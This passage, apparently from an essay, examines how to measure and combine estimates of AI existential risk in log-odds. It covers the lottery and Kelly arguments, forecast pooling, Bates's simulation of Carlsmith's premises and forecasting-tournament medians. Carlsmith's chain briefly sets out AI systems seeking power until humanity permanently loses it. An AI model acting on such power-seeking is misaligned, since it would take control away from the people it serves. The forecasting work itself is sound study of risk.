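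All these figures depend on the assumption that the work helps. Yudkowsky commented on Hazem's post in April 2026 that the hard part is making a person's effect on AI positive, not making it large, because anything people do to AI will obviously outweigh the rest of their impact. In his view, even worthless research does harm by taking up attention, and research presented as more successful than it is encourages false hope. The commenter Michael Dickens believed that much past safety research had done harm by making AI easier to sell, which sped up its development.

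Hazem suggested allowing for this by assuming a 90% chance that doubling the field cuts the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%. That would reduce the expected benefit only from 10% to 8%. The same discussion included a less generous model from the research group Rethink Priorities. Its default settings give a small AI safety project a 96.4% chance of having no effect and, if it has one, a 70% chance that the effect is good. If good and bad effects are equally large, the expected harm cancels three sevenths of the expected benefit. If bad effects are more than about 2.3 times as large as good ones, the project does more harm than good on average.

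The slope magnifies harm as much as benefit, so mistakes do the most damage at even odds, where good work also helps most. At those odds, a project that moves the log-odds 0.1 bits the wrong way lowers the chance of success by 1.7 percentage points. Dickens advised against starting a career in AI safety without a theory of why past safety work did harm and a plan for avoiding more of it. He thought working this out mattered more than adjusting a calculator's inputs.

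## Whether to maximise log-odds or probability

In these examples, everyone choosing between projects wanted the highest probability of success, and used log-odds only to estimate how much a project would raise it. The "death with dignity" post seemed to make log-odds the goal, and Ladish read it that way. In the comments, one reader objected that this goal is incoherent, and Yudkowsky defended it by comparing it to betting.

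### The lottery objection

Suppose humanity can choose between two plans. The first gives a 0.5% chance of survival. The second gives either 0.1% or 1%, depending on a fair coin toss, so its overall chance is the average, 0.55%. That is 0.05 percentage points better than the first plan, or about four million expected lives by Gowers's arithmetic.

In log-odds, 0.1% is −9.96 bits and 1% is −6.63 bits, so the coin-toss plan averages −8.30 bits, which corresponds to a probability of 0.32%. The sure 0.5% is −7.64 bits. Someone who maximises average log-odds therefore picks the sure 0.5%. They would even prefer a sure 0.33% to the coin toss, although 0.33% is 40% less than the coin toss's average probability of 0.55%.

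The commenter pointed out that the answer depends on when she does the calculation. If she treats the second plan as a single 0.55% chance, its log-odds are −7.50 bits, which is better than the first plan. If she instead calculates the log-odds after each possible coin result and averages them, the second plan scores worse than the first.

A trader could exploit someone who maximises expected log-odds. He offers her a 0.55% chance of survival in exchange for her fixed 0.5%, and she accepts. He then tells her that a coin toss will decide whether her new chance is 1% or 0.1%, which lowers her expected log-odds to −8.30 bits. When he offers her a fixed 0.4% instead, which is −7.96 bits, she accepts. The two trades reduce her chance of survival by a fifth, from 0.5% to 0.4%.

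### The principle it breaks

In the usual theory of rational choice under risk, each final outcome has a number, its utility, and a plan's value is the average of these utilities, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences obey four axioms chooses as if maximising this average. *Why you must maximize expected utility* sets out the axioms and concludes that anyone with a consistent direction in which to steer the future must obey them.

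If the only outcomes are survival, with a utility of 1 and probability p, and extinction, with a utility of 0, then expected utility is 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p), which equals p. With other utilities, expected utility is still linear in p. Log-odds are not linear in p, so averaging them gives different answers from averaging probabilities.

The objection relies on the principle that only the final chances matter, however many coin tosses lead to them. *On expected utility, part 2* illustrates this with a ticket that saves five people if a coin lands heads. After heads, the holder may pay a dollar to swap the five certain lives for a second toss, which saves fifteen people or nobody. Someone who would make that swap after heads has in effect chosen a one-in-four chance of saving fifteen, and should be equally willing to choose it before the first toss.

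A standard argument for such principles is that people who break them can end up worse off by their own standards. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes a diner who prefers mushroom pizza to onion, onion to pineapple, and pineapple to mushroom. The diner pays a cent to swap a mushroom slice for pineapple, then swaps pineapple for onion and onion for mushroom for free, and ends up with the original slice and one cent less. Circular preferences are a different fault from valuing a lottery by its average log-odds, but the trader with the survival plans uses much the same trick.

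A person could answer the charge of incoherence by saying that she cares about the chances themselves, so she would value reaching a 1% chance whatever happened next. Her preferences would then be consistent, but they would no longer be about survival alone. Even if humanity survived, she would prefer that its odds had been good.

She would also have to decide which uncertainties to average over. The commenter asked whether ignorance of a logical fact should count the same way as quantum randomness. If she averages over every uncertainty, the average log-odds are undefined, because humanity either survives or doesn't, and those outcomes have log-odds of plus and minus infinity.

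### Reasons to avoid the truth

Suppose humanity's chance of success is already either 0.1% or 1%, both equally likely, and a free test would reveal which. Without the test, the overall chance is 0.55%, or −7.50 bits in log-odds. With it, the average log-odds are −8.30 bits. A person who maximises average log-odds would refuse the test, because she expects it to lower her log-odds by 0.80 bits.

She might refuse the test even if the answer were useful. Suppose that knowing their situation let researchers pick a better plan and raised the chance of survival by half, from 0.1% to 0.15% or from 1% to 1.5%. The overall chance would rise from 0.55% to 0.825%, but the average log-odds would still be only −7.71 bits, so she would prefer not to know. She would accept the test only if it raised both chances by about 74% or more.

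Someone who maximises probability never has this problem with a free test, because she can ignore the result and be no worse off, and she gains if it suggests a better plan.

### Above 50% the preference reverses

The commenter explained the aversion to information by mistakenly calling the logarithm convex. It is concave, meaning that its graph bends downwards, so its average is lower when the values are spread out. The calculation also uses the logarithm of the probability, not of the odds. This makes almost no difference at 1%, but it hides what happens at high probabilities.

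The slope of log-odds against probability is 1/(p(1 − p)), which falls until p reaches 50% and then rises, so the graph bends downwards below 50% and upwards above it. A person who maximises average log-odds therefore avoids gambles when survival is unlikely and seeks them when it is likely.

A 50/50 lottery between a 99% and a 99.9% chance of success gives an overall chance of 99.45%, slightly worse than a guaranteed 99.5%. But the lottery's average log-odds are +8.30 bits, equivalent to 99.68%, while those of the guaranteed 99.5% are only +7.64 bits. Maximising log-odds therefore means choosing the lottery, although it carries a 0.55% risk of extinction instead of 0.5%.

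More extreme gambles give much worse results. A 50% chance of survival is 0 bits and a 99.99% chance is 13.29 bits, so an even lottery between them averages 6.64 bits, the same as a 99% chance. Someone maximising average log-odds would give up a sure 98% chance of survival for this lottery, even though its overall chance is only 75%. An optimist with this goal would be more dangerous than a pessimist, who would only be too cautious.

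### Probability has no expected change, but log-odds can

Under conservation of expected evidence, nobody can expect evidence to raise or lower her own probability on average. *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* was written partly because its writer had used a wrong version of this rule and drawn further wrong conclusions from it. One tempting mistake is to apply the rule to log-odds.

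Take the earlier test, which an AI system will pass with a probability of 80% if alignment is going to succeed and 40% if it isn't. For someone who starts at 20%, the average probability stays the same but the average log-odds fall:

| Result | Probability of the result | Estimate afterwards | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 48% | 33.3% | +1.00 bits |
| Fail | 52% | 7.7% | −1.58 bits |
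| Weighted average | | 20% | −0.34 bits |

Evidence tends to move log-odds towards the truth. For example, a test might add 0.48 bits on average to the log-odds of success if alignment is going to succeed, and subtract 0.55 on average if it is going to fail. Someone who gives alignment a 20% chance of success expects this test to lower her log-odds, because she thinks failure is more likely. Someone who starts at 80% expects the same test to add 0.28 bits.

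Neither of them should change her estimate in advance, because the expected loss or gain comes from the curvature of the scale and is not evidence that the current estimate is too high or too low.

### Yudkowsky's reply and the Kelly rule

Yudkowsky replied that when probabilities are low, it makes sense to maximise log-odds in the short term for the same reason that a gambler should bet only a fraction of her money. His example is a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the stake and a 49% chance of losing it.

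A gambler who wants the highest expected wealth should bet everything every time. Kaarel proves this by working backwards. If she expects to have wealth E before the last bet, she can expect at most 2 × 0.51 × E after it, and only by staking everything. The same reasoning applies to each earlier bet. Each round raises her expected wealth by 2%, but her chance of having any money left after ten rounds is 0.51¹⁰, about 1 in 840.

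The Kelly rule tells her to maximise the expected logarithm of her wealth instead. If she stakes a fraction f, a win multiplies her wealth by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f, so she maximises

0.51 × ln(1 + f) + 0.49 × ln(1 − f)

The slope of this expression is zero when 0.51/(1 + f) = 0.49/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.02, so she should stake 2% of her money. Her expected wealth rises by only 0.04% a round, but she never goes bankrupt, and over a long enough series she will almost certainly end up richer than someone who always stakes some other fraction.

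The usual derivation of the Kelly criterion assumes that the gambler has average luck. *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* describes a game of 100 tosses of a fair coin, starting with $100, in which heads triples whatever the player stakes and tails loses it. The derivation finds the best strategy if exactly 50 tosses land heads. If she stakes a fraction f of her money each time, each pair of one head and one tail multiplies her money by (1 + 2f)(1 − f), which is greatest at f = 1/4. Staking a quarter each time would turn the $100 into about $36,000, while staking everything would leave her with nothing. Staking everything has by far the higher expected value, but all of that value comes from the one series in 2¹⁰⁰ in which every toss lands heads, which the derivation leaves out. Whether she should ignore that series depends on what the money is worth to her.

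Yudkowsky named three conditions for playing this way:

- The player expects later chances to gain log-odds.
- She doesn't expect later chances to gain a lump sum of probability.
- If she gets far enough, further gains eventually matter less, as money does to somebody who already has plenty.

### Testing the analogy

The conditions can be tested on the commenter's two plans. Suppose that after humanity has chosen a plan and the coin has landed, later work doubles the odds of survival several times. The table gives the final probability of survival:

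| Later doublings of the odds | Coin toss between 0.1% and 1% | Sure 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55% | 0.50% |
| 3 | 4.1% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 13.8% | 13.9% |
| 10 | 70.9% | 83.7% |

With three later doublings or fewer, the coin toss is still better. With ten, the sure 0.5% is far better, because those doublings would raise a 1% chance to 91%, a 0.5% chance to 84%, and a 0.1% chance to only 51%. Losing the toss would lower the final chance of survival much more than winning would raise it. A person who cares only about that final probability would then make the same choice as someone maximising log-odds.

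The same holds for Yudkowsky's 51% bet. Starting from a 0.1% chance of survival, a gamble that either doubles that chance or reduces it to zero is worth taking only if four or fewer doublings will follow. Someone maximising expected log-odds would always refuse, because any risk of reaching zero makes the expected log-odds negative infinity.

The choice therefore depends largely on the third condition. Probability can't go above 100%, so gains must level off eventually, but this affects the choice only if humanity might get that far. From one in a million, even ten doublings reach only about 0.1%, where the curve is still nearly exponential in bits and the plan with the higher average stays ahead. Yudkowsky expected only a handful of projects to add a few bits each, so his own forecast doesn't clearly meet the condition.

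But even a small chance of many doublings is enough to make the sure 0.5% the better choice. Suppose there is a 1% chance that ten doublings will follow and a 99% chance that none will. The sure 0.5% then gives an overall chance of 1.33%, and the coin toss gives 1.25%. Most of humanity's chance of success comes from the unlikely case where a lot goes right later, so it makes sense to choose the plan that does best in that case. This is a good argument for Yudkowsky's advice to stay in a position to benefit from a surprise, and Christiano liked log-odds partly for the same reason.

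The second condition looks weaker now than it did in 2022, because the halt that MIRI now campaigns for would add a nearly fixed amount to humanity's chance of survival. A 10% chance of a lasting halt would add about ten percentage points, whether alignment had a 0.1% or a 1% chance of succeeding. If a halt were the only later opportunity, the coin toss would again give a slightly better chance of survival, at 10.50% against 10.45%.

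Later doublings of the odds, however many, would not justify the preference for gambles that comes from maximising log-odds when the probability is above 50%. With such doublings ahead, each further increase in the current probability adds less to the final probability, whatever the starting point, so they always favour caution. Yudkowsky avoids this problem by recommending log-odds only while the chance of survival is low.

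The commenter also argued that, by conservation of expected evidence, someone who expects to gain log-odds from later opportunities should raise her probability of survival immediately. A gambler with $100 today can expect to have more tomorrow, but a person's probability of survival should already include everything that person expects to happen. Someone who would otherwise estimate 0.5% but is certain that her odds will double ten times should put her chance of survival at 83.7% now.

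The rejoinder is right about the overall probability, but it doesn't invalidate the analogy. The 0.5% in the table has to mean the chance of survival if all further work stopped today, which corresponds to the gambler's current wealth. The expected gains then come from actions, not from evidence the estimate left out. The commenter partly allowed for this by suggesting that a more causal model might not raise the probability immediately. Still, anyone who can calculate the overall probabilities, 83.7% and 70.9%, can choose the higher one without the Kelly rule, which is useful to people who can't see that far ahead.

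### A unit and a goal

The two sides ended up closer than the word "incoherent" suggests. The commenter agreed that improving log-odds is a nice heuristic for gradually improving a plan. He or she compared it to solving a logic puzzle by changing one variable at a time to reduce the number of broken constraints, although only a solution that breaks none is any use. Yudkowsky then suggested that people should play for probability in the long term and for log-odds in the short term, at least until they are "out of the curve's basement".

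Another commenter, Vaniver, compared dignity to wealth. People can measure their wealth in dollars without valuing every dollar equally. Likewise, the post could measure dignity in bits without implying that anybody should maximise the average number of bits.

If each action has a known effect, maximising log-odds and maximising probability lead to the same choice, because log-odds always rise with probability. They can lead to different choices when the effects are uncertain. Suppose a funder who puts the chance of success at 1% can support one of two projects. The first will certainly add two bits, which raises the chance to 3.9%. The second has an even chance of adding three bits or nothing, which adds only 1.5 bits on average but raises the chance to 4.2% on average. If no later work will multiply the odds further, the funder should choose the second project.

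The choice of goal also matters to someone who doubts her own pessimism. The case for planning as if humanity were near the middle of the curve assumes she is maximising probability. One commenter noted that someone maximising log-odds has no reason to plan this way, since a bit counts the same anywhere on the curve. The commenter suspected that maximising log-odds was a way to justify working on alignment when success seems almost impossible, and did not find the goal compelling.

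Yudkowsky can still use bits to measure progress too small to show up in percentages, and as a rough guide while much of the work remains. But the objection still applies whenever someone has to average over unknowns. The funder should first convert each possible result into a final probability of survival, accounting for any later work she expects, and then average those probabilities.

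## The same simulation read as 1.6% and as 9.7% risk

The choice between averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds also arises when the estimates come from different people. In 2022 the health economist Alex Bates surveyed people interested in AI risk and fed their answers into a simulation with 5,000 runs. The resulting essay, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, averages the log-odds of the 5,000 results and puts the risk of catastrophe at about 1.6%. The ordinary mean of the same results is 9.7%, which is 2.7 bits higher in log-odds.

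Bates had entered a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropy that put the risk at about 15% and gave 3% as an example of an estimate that would change its direction. The simulation's two averages, 1.6% and 9.7%, fall on either side of that 3%.

### Carlsmith's chain of premises

Bates built the simulation on an argument by Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out six premises that together lead to an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning roughly an event that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. He gives each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, which allows him to multiply them. The table shows his figures beside the averages from Bates's survey:

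| Premise, given the ones above it | Carlsmith | Bates's survey |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI systems that plan, understand power and outperform the best humans at important tasks | 65% | assumed |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 97.2% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | – | 62.5% |
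| Some systems get the chance to do great damage (in Carlsmith's version, they seek power and cause over $1 trillion of it) | 65% | 85.1% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 57.0% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 87.2% |
| Product | 5.1% | 18.7% |

Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, an increase of at least one bit. He had never put much weight on the exact number. When he tried low and high guesses for the premises, the answer ranged from about 1% to 40%, a span of six bits. He also warns that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so a longer chain of premises tends to produce a lower answer. He treats the product as a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises were false.

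### Forty-two people and 5,000 draws

The Future Fund had asked about the risk from an out-of-control AI once somebody has invented artificial general intelligence. Bates therefore dropped Carlsmith's first premise and deadline, and added a premise to exclude deliberate misuse. Forty-two people answered the survey, mostly readers of forums where people discuss AI risk. Fourteen considered themselves at least marginally expert.

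Each run of the simulation picks one person's answer at random for each of the six questions and multiplies the answers, so a single result can combine the views of six people. Bates took this method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why nobody has found any aliens.

Just over half of the 5,000 results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Bates concluded that humanity probably lives in a low-risk world.

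### Why the results pile up near zero

A chain of two premises is enough to produce the same pattern. Suppose that for each premise, half of the respondents answer 90% and the other half answer 10%. The four possible pairs of draws are equally likely:

| First draw | Second draw | Product | Log-odds in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 81% | +2.09 |
| 90% | 10% | 9% | −3.34 |
| 10% | 90% | 9% | −3.34 |
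| 10% | 10% | 1% | −6.63 |
| Average | | 25% | −2.80, or 12.5% |

Three of the four products are below 10%, because one low draw makes the product low and no later draw can raise it. The ordinary mean is 25%, mostly because of the single result of 81%. Averaging the log-odds gives half the ordinary mean. On the log-odds scale, 1% is 3.3 bits below 9%, so the lowest result pulls the average down a long way.

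*'Dissolving' AI Risk* argues that people overestimate the risk because they wrongly expect high and low draws to cancel out. The draws don't cancel in a typical result, but they cancel exactly in the ordinary mean, because the mean of a product of independent draws is the product of their means, however widely the draws vary. If every respondent had answered 50% to both questions, every product would have been 25%, the same as the mean in the table.

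A commenter pointed out that Bates could therefore have found the ordinary mean without a simulation. Multiplying the ordinary averages of the six survey questions gives 9.74%, and the simulation gave 9.65%. (Bates thought the small gap came from missing answers.)

The comparison with aliens also fails here, because the average number of civilisations is a poor guide to the chance that there are any. Suppose God tosses a coin and creates ten billion alien civilisations after heads and none after tails. The average is five billion, but there is a 50% chance that there are none. In the AI case, each result is already a probability, so the average of the results is the overall risk. If God tosses a coin to decide whether the risk is 3% or 33%, the risk before anyone sees the coin is 18%.

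### Two ways of combining probabilities

Linear pooling takes the ordinary average of n probabilities:

p = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The geometric mean of odds multiplies the odds together and takes the nth root:

odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

This is the same as averaging the log-odds and converting back. Forecasts of 1% and 10% have odds of 1:99 and 1:9, or log-odds of −6.63 and −3.17 bits. The average is −4.90 bits, or odds of about 1:30, which is a probability of 3.2%, compared with 5.5% from linear pooling.

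Taking the geometric mean of probabilities instead of odds would be a mistake. For estimates of 99% and 1%, it gives 9.9% for both the event and its opposite, but the two probabilities must add up to 100%. The geometric mean of odds gives 50% for both.

### The case for averaging log-odds

In 2021 the researcher Jaime Sevilla recommended the geometric mean of odds as the default way to combine forecasts. One of his reasons is that differences between very small probabilities barely change the result of linear pooling. Suppose an outsider gives an event a 10% chance and an insider with private information gives it one in 1,000. If the insider's estimate drops to one in 10,000, linear pooling still gives about 5%, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 1.04% to 0.33%.

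Sevilla's theoretical argument is that, with the geometric mean of odds, forecasts can be pooled before or after updating on new evidence with the same result. Suppose forecasters at 1% and 10% both learn something with a Bayes factor of 4. Their estimates rise to 3.9% and 30.8%, which pool to 11.8%. Pooling first and then updating also gives 11.8%, because the evidence adds two bits to the log-odds of every forecast and therefore two bits to their average. Linear pooling gives 17.3% if the forecasters update first and 18.9% if their forecasts are pooled first.

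An opponent replied that this property is a fault, because evidence should also change how much each forecaster is trusted, depending on how strongly they expected it. Suppose the evidence had an 80% chance of appearing if the event was going to happen and a 20% chance if it wasn't. The forecaster at 10% would then have given the evidence a 26% chance of appearing, and the forecaster at 1% would have given it 20.6%. If their weights in the linear average are multiplied by these probabilities, the updated forecasts average 18.9%, and it no longer matters whether averaging or updating comes first. So the argument favours log-odds only if the forecasters must have equal weights both before and after the evidence.

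Sevilla's empirical case is stronger. He cites a 2014 study in which Ville Satopää and colleagues combined the forecasts of 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. Taking the geometric mean of the odds, which is equivalent to averaging log-odds, gave better Brier scores than averaging probabilities. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. A commenter then tested both methods on about 850 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Averaging log-odds gave a mean Brier score of 0.116, compared with 0.122 for averaging probabilities. Giving more weight to recent forecasts made a bigger difference than changing the type of average.

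People could check the answers to these questions within a few years, and the Metaculus questions typically had dozens of forecasters. Nobody can run such a test on existential catastrophes.

### Scaling up the average

Some forecasters go further and multiply the average log-odds by a factor greater than 1, which pushes the pooled probability towards 0% or 100%. The usual justification is that each forecaster has only part of the evidence. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post that opposes Sevilla's recommendation, gives an example. Two experts start at 50%, collect independent evidence, and each arrive at 25%. Each has found evidence of 3:1 against the event, so together they have 9:1, and the right answer is 10%. Averaging either the probabilities or the log-odds gives 25%, but doubling the average log-odds gives 10%.

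Pettigrew and Weisberg prove a general version of this in *Geometric Pooling*. Suppose two people with the same starting beliefs watch separate tosses of a coin that may be biased. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses and the other 30 in 100. If they pool their probabilities for each possible bias geometrically, they end up with the beliefs of someone who has seen 50 heads in 100 tosses. Together they saw 100 heads in 200, so the pooled beliefs reflect the right proportion of heads but only half the data. Linear pooling does worse, because it produces two peaks, near 30% and 70%. A larger exponent in the geometric formula gives all the data its full weight, but if the two people pool again later, it counts the first tosses twice.

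The best factor is hard to know in advance. On the Metaculus questions, a factor of 2.5 made one of the two accuracy scores clearly worse, while about 1.5 improved both. Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden derived a factor that approaches 1.73 for large groups and gives the best worst-case result under certain assumptions. Sevilla tentatively adopted it. Applying a factor of 1.73 to the forecasts of 1% and 10% lowers the pooled estimate from 3.2% to 0.28%. The commenter who had tested the site's forecasts warned that a factor chosen with hindsight may not help in future. Metaculus forecasters had been much too cautious before 2020 but much less so afterwards.

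The starting point matters as well. If the two experts had started at 10% and each arrived at 25%, each expert's evidence would favour the event by 3:1, and combining the evidence would give 50%. Doubling the log-odds would instead give 10%, because it moves the estimate away from 50% rather than away from the experts' starting point. For AI catastrophe, there is no agreed starting point, and most of the people in Bates's survey had probably read the same arguments. Scaling up their average would count those arguments many times.

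### The case for averaging probabilities

*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues that pooling log-odds can break the rules of probability. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and three experts each give 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. By symmetry, each event should get a third, but the geometric mean of odds gives each about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. Rescaling the three figures fixes the total, but then the pooled probability of the first event depends on whether anyone asked about the other two.

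Toby Ord, one of the three people whose method Bates borrowed, also argued against using the geometric mean of odds everywhere. He imagined two surveyors estimating the chance that a rented house will collapse tonight, one at 50% and the other at 0.00000000001%. The geometric mean of odds gives about one in three million, so staying seems safe. Linear pooling gives 25%, which is high enough that a tenant who thinks the first surveyor might well be right should leave for the night.

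A commenter objected that competent surveyors would never disagree so much unless something had gone badly wrong. Ord answered that scientific experts often report such tiny probabilities, because they calculate them from a model and forget to allow for the chance that the model is wrong.

The same two estimates also mean that the house may stand for a very long time. If the surveyors are equally likely to be right, a house that survives ten nights is almost certainly safe, because a dangerous one would have had only about a 0.1% chance of lasting that long. A 25% chance of collapse is the right figure for deciding about tonight, but applying it to every night would underestimate how long the house may last.

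A forecast of 0% causes the most trouble because its log-odds are negative infinity, which forces the pooled probability to 0% whatever the other forecasts are. Bates avoided this by changing answers of 0% to 1% and answers of 100% to 99%. The choice of replacement is arbitrary and can change the result substantially. If one person says 10% and another says 0%, treating the zero as 1% gives a pooled estimate of 3.2%, while treating it as 0.01% gives 0.33%. Linear pooling gives 5.5% and 5.0%, respectively. Bates's rule also treats someone who answered 99.9% as more certain than someone who answered 100%.

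Linear pooling has the opposite weakness. If nine people say that a lottery ticket has a one in 100 million chance of winning and the tenth says 10%, the average is 1%, and the ticket looks like a bargain. The geometric mean of odds gives about one in 20 million. The critic of log-odds accepted this example and suggested dropping the extreme answers and taking the median in such cases. But the tenth person might know something the others don't, and we can't tell from the numbers alone.

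Ord describes a card game in which every way of averaging the forecasts fails. Three players each get one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. The first two look at their own cards, and each says the third player has a 50% chance of winning. Either would have said 0% if they held the king, so the third player must have it and is certain to win, yet any average of the two forecasts is 50%. The right way to combine two forecasts of 50% depends on what the forecasters saw.

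### Partial evidence and rival models

Much of the dispute comes from treating two different situations as one. Averaging log-odds suits forecasters who each hold part of the evidence, because an extreme forecast is then a sign that the forecaster knows more and should have more influence. One of the critic's readers simulated forecasters who each follow the same stream of news up to a random moment. Those who stopped later tended to give more extreme forecasts, and averaging log-odds did better. The critic agreed that there were compelling reasons to average log-odds in that case.

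Averaging probabilities makes sense when someone has several models and thinks one of them is right but doesn't know which. The overall chance is then the ordinary average, as with the coin toss between two chances of survival. For example, a bet that is equally likely to have a 1% or a 49% chance of winning has a 25% chance overall. If it pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss, it earns $5 on average. With the geometric mean of odds, the chance is 9% and the bet would appear to lose $11 on average, so someone using that method would refuse a good bet.

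*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* describes its results as possible worlds, of which humanity lives in one. That is uncertainty over models, so the overall risk has to be the ordinary mean, 9.7%. Another commenter showed that 1.6% contradicts the essay's results. In the simulation, humanity has a 7.6% chance of living in a world where the risk is above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the total.

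One could defend the 1.6% by treating the 5,000 results as 5,000 forecasters with separate evidence. But there were only 42 people, and combining one person's view of incentives with another's view of control creates no new evidence. There is a better case for averaging the log-odds of the 42 people's own answers, since they might know different things. The result then depends enormously on which answers one averages:

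| What is averaged | Averaging probabilities | Averaging log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| The simulated products | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| The product of each person's own six answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| The answers to each premise, multiplied afterwards | 9.7% | 18.7% |
| Each person's direct estimate of the overall risk | – | 23.2% |

The same kind of average, taken over the same 42 people, gives both 2.3% and 23.2%. Averaging log-odds tends to raise estimates that are already above 50%, like those for most of the premises, and to lower estimates near zero, like many of the products. People's direct estimates were also much higher than their own premises implied. Either people are bad at multiplying in their heads, as Bates believes, or the chain of premises leaves out some of what worries them.

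The first two rows show the effect of shuffling answers between people. Ten of the 42 respondents gave at least one answer below 10%, and some of them gave several. Shuffling spreads those answers out, so at least 37% of the simulated products contain one. In an extreme case, Aida answers 10% to all six questions and Bjorn answers 99%. The products of their own answers are one in a million and 94%, with an ordinary mean of 47%. Shuffling their answers lowers the mean to 2.6%. The 9.7% is therefore the right summary of the simulation, but it may be too low as a summary of the respondents' beliefs.

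### Bates's replies

Bates said the strongest argument against the method was that answers might be related. Comparing the simulated results with the products of each respondent's own answers suggested that shuffling might have lowered the estimate by about half. Bates didn't think this was fatal when the uncertainty covers a factor of ten or more. Another reader asked how much the outliers mattered. When Bates removed the lowest tenth of the estimates, the geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to about 7%, so a few very low answers were mostly responsible for the low headline figure.

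Bates accepted that averaging probabilities was obviously better for coins with unknown biases, but thought the survey was a less clear case because its results might still be more like forecasts than like worlds. Bates had only a weak preference for the geometric mean of odds and considered the choice of average less important than the spread of the results. A decision based only on an average can be wrong for nearly every individual case.

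Bates also compared the problem to buying a house that may have faulty wiring. If one electrician did the work, the chance of a fire is 50% a year, and if another did, it is 1%. The owner should rewire or sell the house in the first case and can relax in the second, so it is worth finding out who did the wiring. This is a good reason to look beyond the average, but not a reason to use the geometric mean before finding out.

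However, the survey may not reveal the spread that Bates wants, because each person gave a single probability. Somebody who thinks a coin toss in 2040 will decide humanity's fate gives a risk of 50%. So does somebody who thinks alignment is equally likely to be very easy, with a 1% risk, or very hard, with a 99% risk. Their survey answers are identical, even though they may value the same alignment research very differently.

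Several readers objected to the structure of Carlsmith's model. It requires every step to go wrong before a catastrophe happens, but others, including Nate Soares, think that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. If the same 42 sets of answers had been about six steps all necessary for survival, the simulation would have put the chance of survival at 1.6% or 9.7%, and the risk at 98.4% or 90.3%. Bates replied that Carlsmith's was the only published model with numbers for each step, invited the critics to publish their own, and narrowed the essay's claims to the kind of catastrophe it covers.

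## What forecasting panels say about AI catastrophe, in log-odds

Bates's 42 respondents only filled in a survey. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose studies Philip Tetlock helps to write, has had forecasters write out their reasons, argue with people who disagree and compete for prizes, and it checks their forecasts once the answers are known. The medians of its groups differ by between half a bit and more than eight bits, depending on the people, the event and the date.

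### The 2022 tournament

The institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Williams counts 169 participants: 80 experts on various threats to humanity and 89 superforecasters, people who had been among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. Nobody can reward accuracy about 2100 in time to motivate a forecaster, so for dates after 2030 the institute rewarded people for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would say.

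Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives the median forecasts for AI from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

| Event caused by AI | By | AI experts | Superforecasters | Gap in percentage points | Gap in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 0.02 | 7.6 |
| | 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 1.07 | 5.2 |
| | 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 2.62 | 3.0 |
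| Death of over 10% of humanity within five years | 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% | 0.34 | 5.1 |
| | 2050 | 5% | 0.73% | 4.27 | 2.8 |
| | 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 9.87 | 2.6 |

For both events, the gap grows over time in percentage points and shrinks in bits. The experts' estimate for extinction by 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters', but both round to 0.0%. Measuring the gap in bits shows that the two groups expect very different things from the next few years, but it also makes the disagreement look most serious where the least is at stake. By Gowers's arithmetic, the 2030 gap on extinction amounts to about 1.6 million expected lives and the 2100 gap to over 200 million.

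The choice of scale also affects whether AI looks like a special case. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* says that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI, in percentage points, and closest on nuclear war. For extinction by nuclear war before 2100, the superforecasters' median was 0.074%, and a commenter on the announcement gives the experts' as 0.55%. That gap is about half a percentage point, but in log-odds it is 2.9 bits, almost the same as for AI. People who gave higher estimates for one danger also tended to give higher estimates for the others, so part of the disagreement about AI may be about how fragile humanity is.

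Different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive explain little of the gap between superforecasters and AI experts. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The gap in log-odds shrank only from 3.2 bits to 2.7.

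The experts may not have been typical of their fields. Commenters on the announcement noted that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and worry about AI is common in that movement. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters.

Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts tended to be less worried. Among the top fifth, the median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.24% for experts and 0.088% for superforecasters, a gap of about 1.4 bits in log-odds. But this top fifth included only five AI experts. The superforecasters' advantage at predicting others' forecasts also came from predicting one another, and they are a small group who often discuss forecasts together.

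Few people changed their minds during the tournament, although the institute offered money for persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, 2025) write that this is puzzling if the participants were careful Bayesians, but less so if they were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried others were.

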